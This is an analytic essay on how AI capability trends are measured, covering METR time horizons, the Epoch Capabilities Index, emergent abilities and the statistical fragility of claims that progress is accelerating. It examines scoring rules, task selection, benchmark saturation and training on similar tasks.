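The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. If $h$ is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when $\beta$ is 1 and 45 minutes when $\beta$ is 0.5. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task people can give them with reasonable confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

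The 80% horizon is read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two parameters, so its two ends can't bend independently. If a system gets better at very hard tasks, the curve may flatten and the 80% horizon may fall. METR admits that it originally treated the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

The method breaks down at a 99% success rate. A 12-hour horizon would become about 7 minutes with a slope of 1, or about 4 seconds with a slope of 0.5. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no system could reach 99% at any length, so every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

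### Common misreadings

METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. Many readers instead take it to be how long a system can work unsupervised. The word "serial" excludes work that people could split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

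The hours are also those of a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often finish the same tasks sooner, so an eight-hour horizon often corresponds to less than eight hours of that employee's work.

People can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. Even if a system needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more work to fix.

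The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, who wrote the note, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because systems tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but he still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

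For very long tasks, the meaning of a time horizon is unclear. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely alone. None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so the method doesn't distinguish the two.

### How far one estimate can move

In March 2026, METR tested how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because the model had the longest horizon, and the suite had few tasks long enough to show where it would start to fail. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under several alternative choices. Two of the values are calculated from percentage changes that METR reported.

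| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Weibull curve instead of logistic | about 11 h 10 min |
| All runs under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 h |
| Same slope for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Changing the model's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter, even though its record is now strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit poorly. With a horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 would predict a 99.9% success rate on one-minute tasks, while a slope of 0.6 predicts about 98%. The failures therefore lead to a shallower fitted slope, which also stretches the curve toward longer tasks,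 where there are few data points to constrain it. Changing the failures to successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

METR tried about a dozen other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR tested each method on task families left out of the fitting, the logistic curve with a single slope for all systems predicted results best. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, which seems a better central estimate than 12 hours, although several other methods predicted almost as well.

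Only about 15% of the tasks are public, but leaving them out reduces Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. Almost all of the change comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, success rates rose from 0–50% for Opus 4.5 to 86–100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this type of optimisation problem, in which case a handful of tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

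The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Some of the tasks that seem longest therefore probably only look long because the people METR timed happened to be slow. A model that passes these gets credit for longer tasks than it did. To estimate the effect, METR added noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task above eight hours as eight hours, reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

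METR concludes that most reasonable alternative analyses lower the recent 50% horizons, but that the results stay within the confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. That is probably right, but staying within a wide interval is weak reassurance, because the interval may be centred too high if several corrections all lower the estimate.

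Another correction would raise the horizons. METR drops failed human attempts, so if one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after ten, it records four hours. Accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the right correction may be smaller. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. Nobody has combined all these corrections, and it's unclear whether together they would raise or lower horizons.

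### Why success falls with length

The logistic curve describes how success declines but does not explain why. When METR introduced the method, it suggested that AI agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the individual steps.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a very simple model. Suppose that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human time that a task contains. Its chance of finishing is then

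$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

In a model with a constant failure rate, a system with a horizon of one hour finishes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is $\ln 2 / h$, where $h$ is the horizon, so halving the rate doubles the horizon. If the model were correct, equal multiples of the horizon would mean equal proportional cuts in the failure rate, so going from 3 to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would both cut it to a tenth.

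The model also fixes the ratio between horizons. The 80% horizon should always be about 32% of the 50% horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.6 would be almost 4 hours, whereas METR's logistic fit gives about 1 hour 10 minutes. One rival, the Weibull curve, adds a parameter $k$ that lets the failure rate change with length:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

This is Ord's model when $k = 1$. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's Weibull results for Opus 4.6 imply a $k$ of about 0.5. At that value, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and halving the failure rate at every point quadruples the 50% horizon instead of doubling it.

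A system's failure rate can seem to fall during long tasks even if the system doesn't become more careful as it works. For example, a system might have a constant failure rate within each task, but a 50% horizon of 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, which suit it better. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, or 15% of that. Most attempts that last many hours without failing are on the tasks that suit it, so the average failure rate seems to fall.

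METR's data probably contain this kind of mixture. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures if tasks of the same length had the same chance of success and the runs were independent. The actual share is 83%, so a system that fails a task once will usually fail it again. These repeated failures look more like an inability to do the task than bad luck at some point along the way.

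Ord's model also treats every serious mistake as fatal, while an agent that sees a test fail can often go back and fix the bug. But METR found that the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions predicted unseen task families about equally well. The data don't yet show why long tasks are hard, and someone who needs an 80% horizon has reason to be wary of any figure that depends on one of these curves.

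### Whether ten times longer is always the same gain

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so every tenfold increase in that time adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

The first of two statistical models replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise, and uses the same curve for all the AI systems. The second gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on the flexible curve, the task's family, and features specific to that task. It also allows repeated runs to be more alike than independent runs would be. In both models, the curve converts human time to difficulty.

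To compare the statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their baseline was the logistic model with a shared slope, which METR had found to predict best. Both new models predicted better than this baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same curves, so the new analysis barely changes the estimates for current systems.

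The fitted conversion curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for AI systems. Elsewhere, the curve is close to a straight line. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.4 units of log-odds between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 raises its chance of success on a 3-minute task only from 50% to 60%, while one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours raises its chance on a 30-minute task from 50% to 88%. Another 0.4 units of improvement would raise the first system's horizon from 30 minutes to only about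 48.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the fitted abilities from their second model without converting them into time. After they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Any two sensible measures would agree closely over horizons that range from seconds to many hours, so the high $R^2$ is less remarkable than it sounds. The abilities also match METR's figures better than the second model's own time horizons do, which is more informative than the high $R^2$ itself.

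METR's procedure estimates a system's ability from its results on every task. The straight line fits the whole suite well enough to get that ability about right, but where the true curve is flat, it converts the ability into the wrong number of minutes. For some systems with horizons of a few minutes, the corrected time falls outside METR's 95% interval. METR's chart therefore works well as a measure of ability on software tasks, but less well as a measure of how long a task each system can do. Nguyen and Fithian think that if the curve isn't straight, the plotted numbers shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be valuable.

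Beyond the current tasks, the curve could also flatten or steepen again at lengths of several days, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal the change. This matters for METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks, with human times that are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports at second hand that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week. Even if that is accurate, the number of hours alone doesn't show how much more capable such a system is than one at 16 hours.

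### Five questions for any outside unit

Anchoring could use something other than time, such as the price of a job or the school grade at which pupils can read a text. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions about any such unit:

1. Are the tasks representative, so that solving them shows the capability people care about?
2. Do one difficulty for each task and one ability for each AI system describe the results well, or would more numbers fit much better?
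3. Does the unit have the same objective meaning on every task, does that meaning capture what people want to know, and have the testers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict how difficult tasks are for AI systems?
5. Is the relationship between the unit and difficulty the same all along the scale, so that equal differences mean equal gains?

Their analysis assumes that the answer to the first three questions is yes. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. The poor prediction in that range is also why the answer to the fifth question is no.

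The assumption about the third question is generous. A human time of one hour can come from timing four professionals who finished the task or from one expert's guess at how long it would take, and METR's noise estimates suggest that these aren't equally reliable.

### Where human time predicts badly

If human time hardly predicts success, the fitted slope is close to zero, and small changes in success rate cause large changes in the horizon. Suppose a system's success rate on tasks at its original horizon rises from 50% to 55% and the slope stays the same. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.4 in a domain where the slope is 0.6, but by a factor of 7.4 in a domain where it is 0.1.

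In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Kwa and Cheng (2025) applied METR's method to several other kinds of task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Kwa and Cheng found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure for such questions. One plausible reason is that a person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video whether the question about it is easy or hard, so the human time mostly measures the length of the video.

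The method seems to work in some other domains but gives very different numbers. In the same follow-up, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. If the software horizon were 12 hours, the horizon for visual computer use would be about 7 to 18 minutes. Even a task that takes a person one second, such as finding a button on a screen, can be hard for a model.

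The evidence that human working time predicts AI success is weaker for paid work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicted AI success poorly across this broad range of work. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa wrote in METR's note that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

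The kind of work may affect AI success rates more than its length does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users, though part of this gap may come from differences in task length. METR also reported a difference between kinds of work in its November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

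Even if difficulty for AI systems correlates poorly with human time, tasks might still be ordered on a single scale from easy to hard for those systems. Testers could then report fitted abilities without an outside unit, as the ECI does, or look for a better unit than human time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different unit. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

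## How design choices shape the apparent rate of progress

A trend line connects the scores of models released over several years. Its slope depends on the models, but also on the scoring rule, the starting date, the tasks and the scale. Any choice that affects early and late models differently can make steady progress look sudden or slow.

### Scoring rules and sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. On several tasks, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried people who study AI risks, because it's hard to prepare for an ability that appears without warning.

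Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many of the tasks gave no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ solves the problem with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of solving the problem |
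|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On ten-step problems where every step must be correct, a model could improve from 50% to 70% accuracy per step and still solve fewer than 3 problems in 100. Further improvement would then look like a sudden new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs in different ways. When GPT-3 models did arithmetic, the share of completely correct answers jumped with model size, while a score that gave credit for partly correct answers rose smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities were found with one of two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

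However, people often need complete success. A payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so a system that gets 90% of payments right is far more useful than one that gets 11% right, even if accuracy per digit improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the jump happens, but the jump in usefulness is real. Their explanation matters most for forecasting, because someone who tracks accuracy per step can anticipate the jump.

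Scoring rules probably don't explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against how well models predicted text, instead of against model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring rules. Ho and colleagues cite later work by Schaeffer and colleagues for the point that the choice of metric affects how predictable a benchmark score is.

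### The starting date

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow depends heavily on when the data begin. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its old suite of 170 tasks and its new suite of 228. The last column shows the new suite's doubling times as growth per year.

| Data since | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
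| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't rerun the oldest models, so the 2019 figure for the new suite uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Forecasts depend heavily on which period's growth rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. Reaching a month of human work, or about 167 hours, requires five more doublings, which would take 2.7 years at the rate since 2019, 1.8 years at the rate since 2023, and 1.2 years at the rate since 2024.

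The longer period includes more models, but it averages over years in which companies built them quite differently. The long average will underestimate future growth if the speed-up is permanent, while the recent rate will overestimate it if 2024 and 2025 were an unusual burst. *METR Time Horizons* now puts growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. Growth of 10 times a year implies a doubling time of 110 days, which is between METR's figures for the period since 2023 and the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

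### A different set of tasks

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR changed its tasks, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
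| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new tasks lowered the early estimates and raised the late ones, which made the trend line steeper. In the 749 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old suite, or 5.1 doublings of 147 days each, and 89-fold on the new suite, or 6.5 doublings of 116 days each.

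METR also changed the software that runs the tests. It ran five models on the old tasks using both the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the new software. On the new tasks, both systems gave very similar horizons for the three models METR tried. METR therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance variation between runs.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That isn't very reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the old tasks remained in the suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and that this has slightly changed the quantity it estimates. It considers the new suite better overall, which seems right given how few long tasks the old one had. But METR had timed people on only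 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

A later correction had a smaller effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure. Fixing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would lengthen the doubling time in the comparison above just slightly, from 116 to 122 days.

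### A price trend without a direction

Even the direction of a trend can be unclear in a short series. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates how the price of a completed task changes. It multiplies each model's posted price by the number of tokens the model produces on a fixed set of tests, then uses a regression to adjust for differences in quality.

The paper reports three versions of this series, and their estimated annual rates differ even in whether the price is rising or falling. The pooled version starts in April 2025 and rises by an estimated 0.31 a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. Another version, specified in advance, uses a 13-month window. It shows no price movement until the window has filled, so its base month is March 2026 and it covers very little time.

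Every interval includes zero, so no single one of the three series is enough to establish a trend. *The Price of Intelligence* concludes that the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall, mainly because of the token counts. About 66% of the observations are dated before July 2026 but use token counts measured later, so they can't show whether a model used more or fewer tokens in the earlier months.

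### Why one chart is straight and the other exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. According to Lewis, the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. People use the first chart to argue that progress is steady and the second to argue that it is explosive.

Both methods fit a logistic curve. The ECI score is the fitted ability itself, while METR treats the ability as the logarithm of a time and converts it to minutes or hours. A steady yearly rise in ability therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year.

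Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between the two measures. With $C$ as a model's capability on their original scale, they found

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85. It gives GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2.65, a horizon of about 3 hours. An increase of 0.19 in $C$, or about 4.5 points on the published ECI scale, doubles the horizon. Steady growth of 15 ECI points a year would therefore double the horizon about every three and a half months.

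Lewis finds the same pattern in METR's raw scores, where the share of tasks a model completes has risen in roughly straight lines and completing another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. The exponential growth appears when METR expresses these steady gains as the time humans take to do the tasks.

Lewis suggests that this reflects how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, and a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. For instance, METR's engineers were about 10 times faster than the hired professionals on some tasks from METR's code. Using METR's engineers as the standard would cut those task lengths to a tenth. If the factor were 10 on every task, the horizons would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same.

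Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, this gain of 426 minutes would oddly exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles, because the increase is larger than the whole previous value.

The shape of METR's chart can't show how quickly the economic value of AI systems is growing. Someone who thinks progress is exponential could reasonably argue that a system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, because employers pay for labour by the hour, but that claim needs evidence about value.

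### Curves that agree about the past

Even on a fixed axis, four curves fit METR's version 1.1 data about equally well: a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that eventually levels off.

An invented example shows how curves that agree about the past can produce very different forecasts. Suppose a time horizon $h$, in minutes, follows

$$\log_2 h = 2 + 3t + c\,t(t-2)$$

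where $t$ is the time in years. With $c = 0$, the horizon doubles three times a year. Setting $c$ to −0.15 makes growth slow down, and setting it to 0.15 makes growth speed up.

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 4 minutes | 36 minutes | 4.3 hours | 460 hours |
| Steady | 4 minutes | 32 minutes | 4.3 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Speeding up | 4 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.3 hours | 10,400 hours |

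Over the first two years, the curves stay within about 11% of the steady one. METR's intervals are much wider, so nobody could use such data to tell the curves apart. By year five, the forecasts range from under three months to about five years of full-time work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by testing their predictions. It fits eight shapes to the early part of a series, measures their errors over the next six months, then adds another observation and repeats. The shapes range from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. For each measure that had sped up, several faster-than-linear curves predicted well, so Epoch AI concludes that progress had accelerated but doesn't commit to a particular growth rate.

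The test also covers only short-range forecasts. A curve that predicts well six months ahead may be badly wrong five years ahead, and there is no long record of frontier models to test it on.

### The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* claims that growth in the best ECI score sped up by about 90% in April 2024. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It keeps only those that set a new record, which leaves 17 points, and fits a line with one bend. Of the 5,000 dates it tries for the bend, 8 April 2024 fits best. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

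Two standard statistical comparisons, which penalise the bent line for its extra parameters, favour it over a straight line by about 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The evidence for some acceleration on this scale is fairly good, but the estimate of "almost twice as fast" is much less certain.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the earlier period. Only six of the 17 record-setting models predate the bend, and three of those came out within two months of each other around the start of 2022. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The record then rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months, to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The earlier slope therefore averages a rapid rise in 2022 and a nearly flat year after GPT-4, and the scores behind it are much less precise than recent ones.

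Searching thousands of dates for a bend in the trend can also find one by chance. Ho and colleagues tested a similar procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up. The procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of noise and the period covered. On real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they required to call it an acceleration. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

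The exact date of the bend probably means little. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. That is five months after the estimated bend and outside its 90% interval, which ends in August. The estimate may be early because Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet. If scores jump, a line that can't jump has to steepen before they do to pass near the later points. Epoch AI later ran a comparison that allowed a jump, and the description that performed best gave reasoning models a separate line that started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But reasoning models can't explain all of the acceleration, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached 132.3 in May 2024.

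Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because a busy period contributes more points to the fit. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by filling in a score for every day between releases, and it repeated the analysis with different rules for which models to include. Three of its four measures showed acceleration under every approach: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

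### Which rescalings keep the acceleration

Adding a constant to every ECI score or multiplying every score by one leaves the ratio of 1.85 between the two rates unchanged. Converting the scores to time horizons makes the acceleration look larger. By the formula from Ho and colleagues, a gain of 8.3 points a year multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, and a gain of 15.5 points multiplies it by 11. Even a constant rate on the ECI would look like acceleration when measured in hours, because the horizon would be multiplied by the same factor each year.

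A scale that compresses high scores could remove the acceleration. If each point above 127 counted as much as 0.54 points below 127, both parts of the line would have the same slope. A smooth scale can come close too. If 109 is subtracted from the ECI score before taking the logarithm, the result rises by roughly the same amount in the year before the bend and the year after it, but it is undefined for scores of 109 or below.

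Nobody would choose either scale without a reason, so the existence of such scales is weak evidence against the acceleration Epoch AI reports. Someone who rejects the acceleration needs an argument that the ECI exaggerates differences between high scores.

According to Lewis, benchmark makers want tests that separate current models, since a test on which every model scores 0% or 100% is of little use. The benchmarks therefore change along with the models. Around 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were also good at.

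Suppose a model's reasoning improves by 12 points a year and its knowledge by 4. An index that weights reasoning at 25% and knowledge at 75% rises by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise reasoning's weight to 75%, the index rises by 10 points a year, which is two thirds faster, even though neither skill is improving any faster than before. The ECI doesn't average scores like this, but a shift toward reasoning benchmarks could affect it in a similar way.

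Lewis finds some signs of such a shift. The ECI's slope parameter, which measures how sharply a benchmark separates models, averages about 1.5 times higher for benchmarks released since 2024 than for older ones. METR's suite has a similar change in makeup, since its very short tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. Progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, both charts could show faster progress from 2024 for the same reason, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation of the speed-up than it seems.

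Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, which seems fair. The newer benchmarks may actually be sharper, and the statistical model would then account for the difference and still estimate capability correctly. Old benchmarks may also look less sharp because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. Refitting the index on only old or only new benchmarks would be a natural check, but Lewis didn't try it because the data would be too sparse for a negative result to mean much.

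WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, is a single benchmark, so changes in the mix of benchmarks can't affect it. It showed no acceleration, as Lewis's account would predict. Epoch AI suggests instead that this is because recent training hasn't concentrated on working within WeirdML's limits of five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

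Developers who lag behind the frontier might provide a better test. If the scale causes the bend, their progress should appear to speed up when they pass a score of about 127, whatever the date. If a change in 2024 caused it, their progress should speed up when they adopt that change. But the two explanations could still give similar predictions if those developers started training reasoning models at about the time they passed 127.

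The set of benchmarks is still changing. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks for its collection, seven of which are used to calculate the ECI.

### Saturated and corrected tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. As scores approach the maximum, progress seems to slow even if models are still improving quickly.

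Faulty items can also hide continued progress. Suppose 10% of the items are impossible to pass, and three successive models score 80%, 86% and 89%. The gains shrink from 6 points to 3, which looks like a slowdown. But on the items that can be passed, the failure rate falls faster, from 11% to 4.4% (a 60% cut) and then to 1.1% (a 75% cut).

Correcting a benchmark can make progress look faster than it is. If a fifth of the items are impossible and a model passes 60% of the rest, it scores 48%. After the benchmark's makers repair the faulty items, the same model might score 60%. A chart that mixes scores from before and after the repair would show 12 points of progress that never happened. The makers can avoid this by rerunning old models on the corrected items, if the models' developers still offer them.

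Combining many benchmarks helps with saturation, since harder tests can still distinguish models when easier ones no longer do, but it doesn't solve the problem at the frontier. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where people most want to know whether the rate of progress is changing.

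### Training on similar tasks

A company can raise a model's score without including the test questions in its training data, for example by training it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions because a well-known benchmark uses that format. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024) called this "training on the test task". They distinguished it from leaking the answers and didn't regard it as misconduct.

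"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared older and newer models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Models from after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress at a given amount of computing power had therefore come from better preparation for this kind of test.

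The same experiment is also relevant to emergent abilities. After more training on the task, smaller models scored above chance and the sudden jump in scores became more gradual. Some models that had seemed to lack an ability were mostly unfamiliar with the form of the question.

Whether preparation should count as progress depends on the claim. If customers want help with grade-school mathematics, a model that has practised it is better for them. But the trend in scores on those problems overstates how much models have improved at tasks they haven't practised.

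Ho and colleagues looked for this effect across benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They split the benchmarks by whether a major developer had publicly reported a score, then estimated capabilities from each group. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were higher by 0.12 units, or about a sixth of a year of progress. Random splits often produced differences about as large, so the gap isn't significant evidence that developers had optimised for particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively.

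Comparing scores on the tests companies report with scores on those they don't can miss the broader effects of training. A company that trains heavily on programming, for example, may improve on reported and unreported programming tests alike. Publishing a score is also only a rough sign that a company trained for the test.

Results based on a small set of tasks are especially easy to shift. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks that take a person one to four hours, the range in which the best models fell in 2025. The topics are public, so a company could train on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to influence the result. Passing two more of the 14 tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by about 14 percentage points.

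### Trend claims that survive

Some useful claims about progress depend only on the dates and the order of the scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 on the ECI in December 2024. In Epoch AI's table, the first model with openly available weights to score higher was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, in July 2025. This lag of about seven months is the same on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The lag is still uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap and a different set of benchmarks could change which one ranks higher.

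The frontier's rise is much more certain. On both of METR's task suites, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than 50 times that of the original GPT-4, which was released less than three years earlier. The gap is far larger than the effect of changing the tasks or correcting the fitting procedure. METR estimates a doubling time of about seven months or less for every starting date.

METR also found this kind of growth outside its own tasks. When it applied its method to science questions, mathematics competitions and software in 2025, it found doubling times of two to six months. Answers in these areas are all fairly easy to check, so the finding doesn't establish how fast models are improving at work that is hard to grade.

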